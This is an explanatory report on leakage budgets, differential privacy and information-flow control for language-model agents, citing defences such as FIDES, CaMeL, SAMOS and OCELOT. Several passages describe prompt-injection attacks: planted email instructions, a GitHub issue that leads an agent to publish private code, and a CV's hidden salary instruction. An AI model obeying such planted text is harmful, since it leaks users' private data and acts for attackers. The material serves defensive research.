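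## Can leakage be measured in bits and given a budget?

Suppose each patient's record contains one of 1,024 diagnosis codes, and a clerk may ask yes/no questions about a patient's code without opening the record. The clerk asks whether the code is above 512, then whether it lies in the upper half of the codes that remain, and so on. Seven answers reduce the possibilities from 1,024 to 8, and ten reveal the code. The count kept by a threshold monitor that counts distinct records used in answers would stay at one from the first question to the tenth.

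A query auditor that protects exact values would refuse the tenth question but allow the first nine, whose answers leave only two possible codes. Neither monitor measures how much each answer helps the clerk guess the code.

### Min-entropy leakage

One way to measure this is by the chance of guessing the secret correctly in one try. Let X be the secret and Y what the observer sees. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011), in *Differential Privacy*, use these definitions:

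- Min-entropy before the observation: H∞(X) = −log₂ maxₓ p(x)
- Min-entropy after it: H∞(X | Y) = −log₂ Σᵧ p(y) maxₓ p(x | y)
- Min-entropy leakage: H∞(X) − H∞(X | Y)

If all codes are equally likely, the clerk's best guess is at first right with probability 1/1,024, so the code has a min-entropy of 10 bits. After seven questions that each halve the number of possible codes, the probability is 1/8 and the min-entropy is 3 bits. The answers have leaked 7 bits, each of which doubled the clerk's chance of guessing correctly.

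The more familiar Shannon entropy measures roughly how many yes/no questions an observer needs on average to find the secret. It can make a weak secret look strong. If one code has a probability of 1/2 and 1,024 others share the rest equally, the Shannon entropy is 6 bits, but the min-entropy is only 1 bit because an observer's first guess is right half the time.

A leakage budget requires a number of bits for each answer, and min-entropy provides a simple upper bound. For any prior knowledge, the leakage is at most log₂ Σᵧ maxₓ p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability of answer y given secret x. If the secret fully determines the answer, this bound is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers. A yes/no answer therefore leaks at most 1 bit, and a month of birth at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. The hospital could allow each clerk 6 bits per patient and refuse any question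 that would exceed that total. This rule overcounts repeated questions, which reveal nothing new.

It can also allow a dangerous question, because the formula averages over the possible answers. Suppose the clerk first asks whether the code is 417. If the answer is yes, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance, the clerk learns the code. Otherwise, 1,023 codes remain. The average chance of a correct guess rises from 1/1,024 to 2/1,024, so this question leaks exactly 1 bit, the same as a halving question. A hospital that wants to rule out a lucky guess has to check each possible answer separately.

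### Limiting what the asker could believe

Mardziel, Magill and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies*, proposed a monitor that does this. For each asker, it stores a probability for every possible value of the secret, as an estimate of what that asker believes. It handles a new question in four steps:

1. List every answer that is possible under the stored probabilities.
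2. For each one, calculate what the asker would believe after receiving it.
3. If any of these answers would give some value a probability above the limit, refuse.
4. Otherwise, release the true answer and store the updated probabilities.

Step 3 includes answers that the real secret would not produce, so a refusal reveals nothing about the secret.

With a limit of 1 in 10, the monitor answers six halving questions about the diagnosis code, which leave 16 codes and a chance of 1 in 16. It refuses the seventh because either answer would leave 8 codes and a chance of 1 in 8. It also has to refuse every other exact yes/no question that would tell the clerk something new, because 16 codes cannot be split into two groups of at least 10. Even at the start, the monitor would have refused to say whether the code was 417, because a yes would have left only one code.

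The extended version, *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies using Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (2013), gives an example in which the same request becomes dangerous when repeated. A man wants advertisers to have at most a 20% chance of guessing his birthday. An advertiser asks whether it falls in the seven days starting with day 260 of the year. The monitor can answer because a yes would leave seven possible days, or a chance of about 14% for each. It answers no, which rules out those days. The next day, the advertiser asks about the seven days starting with day 261. Only day 267 is still possible, so a yes would identify the birthday, and the monitor refuses to answer regardless of the real date.

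Limits can also cover combinations of facts. Mardziel and colleagues cite estimates that postcode, birth date and gender together uniquely identified 87% of Americans in the 1990 census and 63% in the 2000 census. A person might accept a 1 in 5 chance that an advertiser guesses their birth date, but only a 1 in 100 chance that it guesses all three facts.

Updating a separate probability for every possible value would be slow when there are many values, so the researchers' program groups values into regions and stores upper and lower bounds on the probabilities in each. Any error overstates what the asker knows, so the program may refuse a query unnecessarily but never answers one it should refuse. For the birthday questions, the fastest version found the exact probabilities in about 0.008 seconds. That version describes each region by a separate range for each variable, but for a query about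 whether an object was within a certain distance of a place, it overestimated the asker's chance of guessing the location as 100%. A version with more flexible regions handled the query exactly.

*Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference* (2017) adapts these policies to databases. An administrator specifies a fact, a group of users and a limit on how confident those users may become that it is true. For example, the hospital could require that nobody outside the cancer department become more than 10% confident that a certain patient has cancer.

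### When the asker knows more than the monitor assumes

The monitor can do its arithmetic correctly and still reach the wrong verdict, because the result depends on the probabilities it starts with. Suppose the clerk saw the patient leave the fracture clinic, which uses only 64 of the 1,024 codes. The clerk asks six questions, each of which halves both the full list and the clinic's list. The monitor calculates that 16 codes remain, but the clerk started with 64 and has only one left.

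The charge of 6 bits was correct, since the clerk's chance of guessing the answer rose by a factor of 64, from 1/64 to certainty. But leaking 6 bits is safe only if the clerk is uncertain enough about the answer beforehand, and the monitor's estimate of that uncertainty was wrong.

Mardziel and colleagues suggest basing the starting probabilities on public statistics such as a census, and keeping several sets of probabilities when the asker may have inside knowledge. The monitor then answers only if every set stays within the limit. If the hospital added a set for the fracture clinic, the monitor would answer two of the clerk's questions and refuse the third, which would reduce 64 codes to 8. But it would apply the same restriction to clerks who had never seen the patient. An administrator also has to think of the right sets in advance.

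As with query auditors, keeping a separate record for each user misses collusion, while keeping a shared one leads to more refusals. When answers are partly random, an unlikely answer may make its recipient less certain of the truth, so a shared belief can also understate what someone who never saw that answer knows. The researchers suggest tracking both individual and shared beliefs, and refusing to answer if either exceeds the limit.

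### What did this particular answer leak?

A no to "Is the code 417?" leaks only about 0.001 bits, so charging the full bit uses far more of the budget than the answer leaks. A monitor could waste less of the budget by basing each charge on the answer it gave. However, *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) shows that the usual way to calculate such a charge can give misleading results.

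In one of their examples, taken from Bielova, a secret has three possible values with probabilities of 7/8, 1/16 and 1/16. A program reveals only whether the secret is the first value, and in this case it is not. The observer has learned something, but was 7/8 confident of one value before and now has to choose between two equally likely ones. The leakage is −0.33 bits measured by Shannon entropy, and about −0.8 bits measured by the chance of a correct guess. A monitor that used either figure would increase the observer's remaining budget after giving away information.

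The usual calculation goes wrong because it judges the observer's earlier guess by the observer's earlier beliefs. Soares and colleagues use the observer's beliefs only to determine the guess, then judge that guess against a baseline, the best available information about the truth. Given the program's output, the observer's original guess had no chance of being right and the new one has a chance of 1/2, so the leakage is positive with this method.

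In another example, a health database reports whether it contains a case of a disease, and the report is true with probability 2/3. Engineers add a second step that leaves every "no" unchanged but turns half of the "yes" reports into "no". Suppose the first step produces "yes" and the second changes it to "no". Someone who saw the first report would be 2/3 confident in "yes", while someone who sees the final one is only 5/9 confident in "no". By the usual measure, the second step therefore appears to have made the system safer. But if the database contains no case, the second step has replaced a wrong guess with a right one.

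A monitor cannot yet track a leakage budget by simply adding up the new measure's values. Soares and colleagues prove that leakage is never negative for a single step of analysis, but it may be negative over several steps. Also, if the monitor used the real secret as its baseline, the remaining budget would depend on the secret, and a refusal could reveal it.

### Why accurate statistics have to run out

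There is a mathematical reason to limit answers to statistical questions about many patients. Dinur and Nissim proved in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003) that a database cannot answer too many questions accurately without revealing most of its contents.

Suppose each of *n* patients either has an infection or doesn't, and the hospital will report the number of infections in any group with an error of at most E. Someone who has the answer for every possible group can choose any list of infected patients that fits all the answers, and that list will be wrong about at most 4E patients.

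To see why, take the group of patients whom the list wrongly calls infected. The true number of infections in this group is zero, but according to the list it is the size of the group. Both numbers are within E of the hospital's answer, so the group has at most 2E members. The same reasoning applies to the patients whom the list wrongly calls uninfected. With 1,000 patients and errors of up to 10, the list is right about at least 960 of them.

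Asking about every possible group drawn from 1,000 patients would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ questions, which is impossible. But Dinur and Nissim also showed that if the errors are small compared with √n, an asker can reconstruct almost the whole list from a number of random groups that grows only slightly faster than *n*. For the hospital's 50,000 patients, √n is about 224, which is only a rough threshold because the theorem describes what happens as databases grow. The hospital must therefore either limit the number of accurate answers or make its answers less accurate as it gives more of them. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of reconstruction among the attacks that differential privacy protects against.

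### The differential-privacy budget

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the published results. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every two databases D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Differential Privacy in Data Publication and Analysis*, describe the earliest and most widely used method, which adds random noise from a Laplace distribution to each answer. Changing one record changes a count by at most 1, so noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough. If the hospital sets ε to 0.1, each count is off by 10 on average, and changing one patient's record changes the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%.

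Privacy losses add up across answers, so ten answers that are each 0.1-differentially private are together 1-differentially private. A hospital with a budget of 1 would give those ten and refuse the next. Suppose someone believes that a patient has a 10% chance of having a certain condition. The ten answers can multiply the odds by at most e, about 2.72, which raises the probability to at most about 23%. This assumes that the patient's condition does not affect other people's records.

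The budget's limit on the odds holds even for someone who already knows every other record in the database, so the budget does not require a model of the asker's beliefs and avoids the weakness of belief tracking. Mardziel and colleagues acknowledge this advantage over their own method.

Alvim and colleagues connect the two ways of measuring leakage. For a database of *u* people with *v* possible values each, ε-differential privacy limits the min-entropy leakage to

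u × log₂(v × e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε)).

With 1,024 diagnosis codes and a total ε of 1, this is about 1.44 bits for one patient when every other patient's record is known, compared with 7 bits for the clerk's seven exact answers. For all 50,000 patients it is about 72,000 bits. Conversely, a small limit on total bits does not guarantee differential privacy. Publishing one named patient's code would leak only 10 of the database's 500,000 bits, but it would completely expose that patient. Total bits, like a count of records, can therefore be the wrong unit for a budget.

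Differential privacy cannot replace exact access to individual records. With an ε of 0.1, the standard method for answering a yes/no question about one person gives the true answer only 52.5% of the time, which is hardly better than a coin toss. The help desk could not work with such answers, but differential privacy is suitable for researchers who want totals.

Even totals become inaccurate when there are many of them. If the hospital divides a budget of 1 equally among 10,000 counts, the average error of each is 10,000 patients. A result called advanced composition gives much better terms in exchange for a small probability δ that the privacy loss exceeds the stated limit. In the version given by Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, *k* answers at a cost of ε each have a total cost of

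ε × (e^ε − 1) × k + ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ)).

With δ at one in a million, 10,000 counts now fit within a budget of 1 with an average error of about 540. For a handful of answers, simple addition is the better rule. Ten answers at 0.1 each add up to 1, compared with about 1.8 under this formula.

### Privacy filters

Researchers rarely know in advance how much accuracy they will need. A researcher might use 0.01 units of the budget on a rough count and, if the result looks interesting, another 0.3 on a more precise one. The total used then depends on earlier answers, and therefore on the private data.

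The older composition theorems let a researcher choose each question after seeing earlier answers, but they require the number of questions and the privacy loss allowed for each to be fixed beforehand. Rogers and colleagues pointed out this limitation and introduced the privacy filter to remove it. Before each query, the filter checks the losses so far together with the proposed one, and either allows the query or halts the session. A valid filter's guarantee holds however the researcher chooses the questions and the loss allowed for each.

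Rogers and colleagues proved that simple addition makes a valid filter. The hospital can let a researcher choose the privacy-loss limit for each query along the way, and refuse any query that would bring the sum of the limits above 1, with no loss of protection. The advanced composition formula is not safe to use this way. It gives a lower total because the privacy losses from many noisy answers partly cancel out. A researcher who sees how the losses are adding up can choose when to ask a query with a high limit, which may spoil the cancellation. Rogers and colleagues also built a filter whose total grows at the same rate as in advanced composition, but with larger constants, so it stops the researcher sooner than the advanced formula would.

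They also defined a privacy odometer, which reports the loss so far without a preset limit. In some cases an odometer must give a looser bound than a filter, because its bound has to hold whenever the researcher decides to stop.

Later work has reduced the penalty for this flexibility. *DDUO* (2021) mentions filters by Feldman and Zrnic for Rényi differential privacy, a variant that measures privacy loss more finely. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) presents filters that match the advanced composition theorem, including its constants. According to Regehr and colleagues, the best such filter is still somewhat more restrictive than the most exact accounting for privacy losses fixed in advance, because it must convert between two measures of privacy.

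Gaussian differential privacy compares privacy loss to the difficulty of telling apart two bell curves whose centres are μ apart. Choosing each query's μ in light of earlier answers does not loosen the bound on the total loss. The squares of the μ values add up, so 100 queries at 0.1 each give a total of 1, whereas simple addition would give 10. Regehr and colleagues improved the filter that enforces this limit, and on average their version eventually permits about 57% more queries that satisfy the original ε definition.

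Tracking the exact privacy loss of every query can fail to enforce a budget when a researcher chooses queries based on earlier answers. The exact loss is a curve, and the curves of two queries can cross, so that each query reveals more than the other in some situations. A researcher can look at the first answer and then pick whichever second query reveals more in that case. This can exceed the budget even if either query would have stayed within it when chosen in advance. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) gives a condition under which this happens after only two queries. Regehr and colleagues prove that, apart from some unusual cases, exact tracking is safe for every budget only if the permitted queries and all their combinations can be ranked from least to most revealing. Most realistic sets of queries can't be ranked this way. However, the true loss exceeds the intended budget by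 a factor that grows only slowly with the number of queries.

### Setting and renewing the budget

None of these theorems determines what the hospital's budget should be. Yang and colleagues listed the practical meaning of ε as an open problem because database owners find it hard to judge how much protection a given value provides. They also noted that differential privacy may be too weak when records are closely related. If five members of a household always catch the same infection, changing the household's status changes five records, and a budget of 1 allows the odds to change by a factor of up to e⁵, or about 148.

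A budget that never renews eventually runs out, and the database can then answer no new questions. If the hospital instead starts a new budget of 1 every month, the total for records that stay the same is 12 after a year, and the limit on how much the odds can change rises to a factor of about 160,000. Separate budgets of 1 for twelve researchers who share their results also add up to 12. A single permanent budget avoids both problems, but the first researchers may use all of it.

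## How does per-flow information-flow control work, and what does it cost?

Flow control compares labels, so it doesn't need the threshold between safe and unsafe totals that access caps and leakage budgets both require. The hard parts are choosing a label for a mixture of data and deciding what to do when the rules forbid a release that somebody legitimately needs.

### Labels and the "may flow to" order

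Most systems still use the mathematics of Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). A relation written ⊑, meaning "may flow to", orders the labels. For example, public ⊑ secret holds but secret ⊑ public does not, so public data may enter a secret file but secret data may not enter a public one. Some pairs of labels have no order. If the hospital labels some data "radiology only" and other data "billing only", neither kind may flow to the other department.

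A label can also list the people who may read the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) uses such labels for software agents. Let S be the set of people who may read a piece of data and R the set of people who would receive it through a certain sink. The system allows the flow if R ⊆ S, that is, if every recipient may already read the data.

When a program combines data labeled x with data labeled y, the result needs the label x ⊔ y, called their join, which is the least strict label to which both may flow. If labels are lists of permitted readers, the join is the intersection of the lists, since only people who may read both sources may read the result. An empty list would also be safe, but then nobody could read the result.

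Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with email. Alex asks an agent to deal with the unanswered messages in his inbox. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. Only Alex and Priya may read the first message, and only Alex and Marco may read the second. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes has the label

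{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

The agent may therefore send a summary to Alex automatically, but not to Marco or even Priya. If Priya had copied Marco into her message, the label would be {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could reply to Marco without asking anyone.

Integrity labels use the same mathematics to record who could have influenced the data. Trusted data may flow to an untrusted destination but not the other way round, and a mixture of trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. A system can use these labels to stop an agent from making a payment based on text that a stranger wrote.

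Joining a label with itself changes nothing, so ℓ ⊔ ℓ = ℓ. This is the mathematical reason why labels cannot count.

### Noninterference, copying and branching

The strictest goal of flow control is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982. A program satisfies it if changing a secret changes nothing that an unauthorised observer can see. For a program P without randomness, the condition is that

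if d₁ =ₗ d₂, then P(d₁) =ₗ P(d₂),

where =ₗ means that two states of the data agree on everything public.

A program can break this condition by copying secret data, for example by pasting a diagnosis into an email. The email still contains the secret if the program translates or summarises the diagnosis first. Both cases are explicit flows, which the join rule covers.

An implicit flow goes through a decision. Suppose the hospital's agent runs this instruction:

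```python
if patient.infected:
    send(cleaner, "Please deep-clean room 12")
```

The message contains nothing from the patient's record, but a cleaner who knows the rule learns that the patient in room 12 has an infection. If no message arrives, the cleaner learns that the patient doesn't have one. A system that labelled only the messages sent would miss this second case.

*SPA* (2026), a design for agents that plan before they act, tracks implicit flows with a program-counter label. As a checker works through the plan, this label records the restrictions on any data that determines whether the current step runs. Every step inside a branch or loop inherits those restrictions. The message to the cleaner would therefore have the same label as the patient's record, even though the message's wording is fixed.

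Costa and colleagues use a weaker property than noninterference, called explicit secrecy, because they considered noninterference too restrictive. Under noninterference, an agent that had read anything secret could, in effect, no longer use any tool whose effects the public might see. Explicit secrecy covers the copying of secret data but not decisions based on it, so someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something about the secrets. The guarantee also doesn't cover leaks through signals such as timing and the length of network messages.

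### Why useful systems need declassification

Strict noninterference would stop much of the hospital's ordinary work. A bill to an insurer depends on the patient's treatment, and published waiting times depend on thousands of records. Even a login page breaks the rule, because rejecting a wrong password reveals that the real one is something else.

The hospital therefore needs declassification, which might let the billing office send an insurer the cost of a treatment but not the doctor's notes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) also describes endorsement, the matching exception for integrity, in which a system treats selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose.

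Labels would offer little protection if a planted email could trigger these exceptions. Robust declassification prevents this by allowing a release only when trusted data alone led to the decision. Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel follows this rule by allowing a message if the decision to post came from a trusted context, such as the user's own request. Otherwise, it checks whether every channel member has permission to read the content and, if any member doesn't, sends the message to a person for review. The policy doesn't catch a user's own mistakes, however. If Alex asks the agent to post the sales figures to the wrong channel and no untrusted text has influenced the agent, the policy allows the message without checking who is in the channel.

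### Label creep

Each join leaves a label unchanged or makes it stricter, so restrictions build up as data mixes. Without declassification, this label creep continues until the system can send very little to anyone. Suppose each document in an office is open to an independently chosen random 80% of the staff. A given colleague has an 11% chance of being allowed to read a summary of ten documents, and about a 1% chance of being allowed to read a summary of twenty.

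In an ordinary program, designers can limit label creep by tracking each value separately. If a program reads a patient's diagnosis into one variable and the visiting hours into another, a message that uses only the second can stay public. But a language model reads everything in its context as one stream, and any part of it may influence any word the model writes. The only label certain to be safe for its output is therefore the join of the labels of everything in the context. Once the hospital's agent opens a patient's record, its next answer about visiting hours inherits that record's label. In Microsoft's example, even a reply that told Marco only "I'll get back to you next week" would need approval.

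Splitting the work among several agents helps, since each has its own context. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured how much this helps in a simulation without a language model. They generated 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each and divided the calls among five agents. Some calls introduced sensitive data, and an agent that received any of it kept the sensitive label for the rest of the task. The researchers measured the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or ran under its label.

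This share depended on how the agents were connected. With four sensitive calls, sending messages through a central coordinator raised it by about five percentage points over the ideal layout, in which agents exchanged data directly whenever one needed another's results. Connecting the agents in a ring raised it by about three points. Connecting every agent to every other one did not raise it, but the number of connections to monitor grows from 10 with five agents to 190 with twenty. Using more agents reduced the share, as did giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents.

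Even in the ideal layout, some calls that didn't introduce sensitive data still ran under that data's label, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that better design cannot replace declassification. They counted calls that a policy might block, not tasks that failed, so their results don't show how much useful work a real system would lose.

### Hiding data from the planner

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, slows label creep by hiding data from the model that makes the decisions. It builds on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to use two language models. A planner chooses which tools to call, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't call any tools. If a user asks for a summary of three emails to go to a colleague, FIDES proceeds as follows:

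1. The planner calls the email tool. FIDES labels the contents as untrusted, stores them in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise the variable. The summary goes into a second variable, which is also untrusted.
3. The planner calls the messaging tool with the colleague's name and the second variable. FIDES checks the labels, inserts the summary and sends it.

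The policy requires a trusted source for the decision to send and for the recipient's name, but not for the message text. An instruction planted in one of the emails could corrupt the summary, but it couldn't redirect the message or trigger another, because the planner never reads that instruction.

This works as long as the plan doesn't depend on what the emails contain. Suppose the user asks the agent to create a calendar entry only if someone has requested a meeting. The planner then has to learn whether anyone did. It can open the variable, which makes its whole context untrusted and restricts what it may do next. Or it can ask the quarantined model a yes/no question. The answer carries at most one bit, so a policy can let the planner act on it, though an attacker could still make the answer wrong.

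FIDES includes this limit in the label, alongside the permitted readers and the level of trust. But the join of two yes/no labels is another yes/no label, so the label doesn't record how many such answers the planner has received. Ten yes/no answers could identify one of 1,024 diagnosis codes. A policy that relaxed the rules for yes/no answers about secrets would need a separate leakage budget to limit the total leaked.

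CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) also separates planning from reading. Its planner writes the plan as code, which runs in a custom Python interpreter. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes CaMeL's labels as pairs recording which sources influenced a value and which components may read it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) states that a CaMeL plan cannot depend on what the tools return while it runs. A FIDES planner may look at the results, but doing so results in a stricter label.

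### Task success and attack success

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. They planted instructions in the data the agents would read, assuming the attacker knew which tools were available. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 152 attacks succeeded against an agent with no defences. FIDES allowed 21 with its policy checks turned off and none with them on.

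The basic agent, which hides nothing from the planner, also stopped every attack with policy checks. The checks therefore provided the security, while hiding data let the agent complete more tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed without an attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
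| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

On average, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the basic agent with checks, but far fewer than the unprotected agent. Kolluri and colleagues report a loss of up to 30% from such policies on this benchmark, citing the evaluations of FIDES and CaMeL.

Some of the losses came from the model and others from the policy. GPT-4o often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls, which explains much of the poor result for travel. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Newer models would probably reduce these errors further. But many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as to make a payment. The policy is meant to block this, so even a better model can't complete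 these tasks without an exception to the policy.

The perfect security result also depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so none of those attacks could come from a wrongly trusted field. An organisation that labels its own data has no list of the attacks it will face. Costa and colleagues inferred an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, although one of them might have shared it more widely.

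### How often a person has to approve

When an action fails the policy check, the system can block it or ask a person. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations made flow control look worse than it is, because they compared flow-controlled agents that had to finish tasks without human help with unprotected agents that no sensible organisation would leave unsupervised. Many commercial agents already ask for approval before any action with consequences. With flow control, an agent can skip that request whenever the labels show that the action is safe.

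The researchers therefore counted how many approvals each agent needed on the AgentDojo tasks it completed. They also introduced PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the labels and policies and tries to avoid breaking them. The results for o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, were:

| Agent | Approvals needed in total | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
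| Basic, with labels and checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | about 17 | 59.1% |

The gap between PRUDENTIA and FIDES was wider with o4-mini, a later model. PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, but PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

PRUDENTIA reduces approvals partly by letting a person endorse an input instead of approving each action based on it. If an email lists ten jobs, the person can endorse the email once, which is faster than approving ten actions. But the agent then treats everything in the email as trusted, so a person who overlooks a hidden instruction has approved that too. Kolluri and colleagues decided not to offer this option for declassification because whether someone may receive private data depends on the situation, so a person must approve each release separately.

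On WASP, a benchmark of tasks on simulated GitLab and Reddit websites, PRUDENTIA stopped every attack and needed no approvals. Attacks diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the website. But the agent could complete the tasks, which were posting a comment or voting for a post, without reading any untrusted text. The AgentDojo results are a better guide to tasks where the agent must act on what it reads.

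These experiments assumed that people always approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones. In practice, people get used to clicking "approve", a problem known as confirmation fatigue. Fewer requests should help, and each request can use labels to show where the data came from and who would gain access to it. Neither study measured whether these changes improved people's decisions.

### Coarser labels

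Labelling every field of every document takes a lot of work. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes SAMOS, which labels the tools instead. SAMOS is a gateway for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A developer or administrator marks each tool as high or low confidentiality, once for the data it reads and once for the places it writes to. All calls pass through the gateway, which keeps one label for the whole session.

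Ntousakis tested SAMOS on a known attack on the code-sharing service GitHub. An attacker posts a problem report in a public project, with instructions that lead the agent to read the owner's private projects and publish what it finds. In SAMOS, reading the public report marks the session as low, and the gateway then refuses the attempt to read a private project. Microsoft's design for the same attack lets the agent read private code, but blocks public posts once the session contains both private and untrusted data.

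The earlier refusal is simpler, but it would also stop a programmer's agent from comparing a public bug report with private code, even if the agent published nothing. A single label for each tool doesn't suit GitHub's file-reading tool, which opens both public and private projects. Ntousakis suggests splitting that tool in two or having it return a label with each file. The thesis presents one case study and doesn't measure how often SAMOS blocks legitimate work.

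### Measuring the strength of influence

Geometric Information Flow takes the opposite approach, and tries to find out which parts of a model's context affected its output. In Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, the method makes small changes to the numbers that represent a passage inside the model, and calculates how much the probabilities of the next word shift. Its score for a passage is

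½ log det(I + τM),

where the matrix M describes how sensitive those probabilities are to the passage and τ sets the size of the changes. A passage with no effect has M = 0 and a score of zero.

In the researchers' example, an agent screens job applicants, and one CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. The hidden instruction scores 82 bits of influence on the agent's recommendation, compared with 27 for the employer's hiring criteria and 16 for the remaining text. Simple labels would mark the recommendation as untrusted whenever the agent read any CV. The scores show that in this case an untrusted passage dominated the result.

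On three benchmarks, the method found nearly all the harmful flows. A system that flagged everything would also do this, so a small language model then made the final decision on the suspicious passages. This combination matched or beat GPT-5.5, a much larger model that judged the cases directly, at up to 81 times lower cost. The scores can also come from a smaller model than the one in use, which helps when a company doesn't give customers access to its model's internals.

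This method is precise, but its verdicts are less certain than those of a label check, which always gives the same verdict for the same labels. A language model makes the final decision, and it can be wrong. Štorek and colleagues prove only that their score doesn't understate the true flow in the limit of very small changes to a passage, but an attacker can rewrite the whole passage. The score is in bits, but these measure how visible such small changes would be in the output, not how much the output reveals about a patient, so the hospital couldn't deduct them from a leakage budget.

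## How well do cumulative monitors protect language-model agents?

A leakage budget is easiest to run when it is obvious how much each answer can leak, such as 1 bit for a yes/no question. It is not obvious how much an agent's free text leaks. If the hospital's agent tells a taxi company that a patient "will need help with the steps after Tuesday's operation", the monitor has to estimate, before the message is sent, how much it reveals about her diagnosis. Language models are good at such judgments, but planted text can mislead them, so an attack that misleads the agent may also mislead a monitor that relies on a language model.

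The few systems that keep a running total for agents are new. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in language-model agents, lists privacy-budget accounting across a whole session as an open problem. It also finds that only a few defences address leaks that build up over a session, and that those defences are the least mature.

### How OCELOT charges for a message

Xie and Li (2026), in *OCELOT*, leave the judgment to a language model and the decision to an ordinary program. Their monitor runs on the user's own computer. It intercepts everything the agent sends out, including the text that goes to the company hosting the agent's model, and handles each message in five steps:

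1. A small language model, the labeller, marks each piece of the message that touches a protected fact. It notes whether the recipient needs that piece and proposes a way to release it.
2. A program with fixed rules, the verifier, checks the labels against a rulebook for this type of task. If the labeller has skipped a piece that the rulebook covers, the verifier treats it as highly sensitive.
3. The verifier looks up a charge in bits for each piece and adds the charges together. It multiplies the sum by 1 for a service that the task requires, by 2 for a recipient that may keep records but isn't hostile, and by 4 for one that an attacker may control.
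4. If the message would take the running total over the budget, the verifier tries less revealing versions. If none of them fits the budget and still serves the task, it refuses or asks the user.
5. Otherwise, it records the charge in a ledger and releases the message.

A less revealing version might give a year of birth instead of the full date, use a standard phrase, black out the detail or omit it. In the paper's example, an agent buying a plane ticket has a budget of 4 bits. The passenger's name counts as 1.2 bits and the date of birth as 1.4, so sending both to the airline uses 2.6 bits. Sending both to a flight-search site that may keep records would use 5.2 bits and exceed the budget. The rulebook would forbid it anyway, because a search doesn't require either detail.

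Xie and Li set the charges by experiment. They showed two language models many messages in each version and asked them to guess the protected fact. For each message, they measured the min-entropy leakage, which is how many times the message doubled the probability of the best guess. The charge is an upper 95% confidence bound on these measurements. If the labeller and the rulebook differ on which fact a piece reveals, the verifier uses the highest possible charge, so a misled labeller can't lower a message's charge.

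The verifier checks the sum of the recorded charges before every release, so the sum can never exceed the budget, whatever the language models do. The recipients' actual knowledge stays within the budget only if the charges are high enough. Xie and Li test whether they are, but don't claim to prove it.

### What the running total added

The researchers compared OCELOT with five other defences on five benchmarks with 4,517 test cases in total. Two other language models, stronger than those used to set the charges, estimated how much each run leaked. The researchers then counted the runs that leaked more than 4 bits, enough to make an observer 16 times as likely to guess a secret.

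One of the five, which the paper calls AgentDAM, estimates the leakage of each message but blocks nothing, so adding a ledger to it isolates the effect of a running total. The last two columns below are for the paper's own 500-task benchmark.

| System | Runs over 4 bits | Average leakage (bits) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDAM | 52.6% | 2.84 | 89.8% |
| AgentDAM with a ledger | 7.2% | 1.42 | 78.4% |
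| OCELOT with a simple rule-based labeller | 0% | 1.07 | 81.9% |
| Full OCELOT | 0% | 0.31 | 91.3% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0.52 | 62.3% |

Xie and Li also tried a stateless version of AgentDAM that blocked any single message whose estimate was too high. It let 28% of runs go over 4 bits, compared with 7.2% for the ledger, which used the same kind of estimate. This is some of the most direct evidence that remembering earlier messages helps. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the two versions may have blocked different numbers of messages, and the paper doesn't report how many tasks the stateless version completed.

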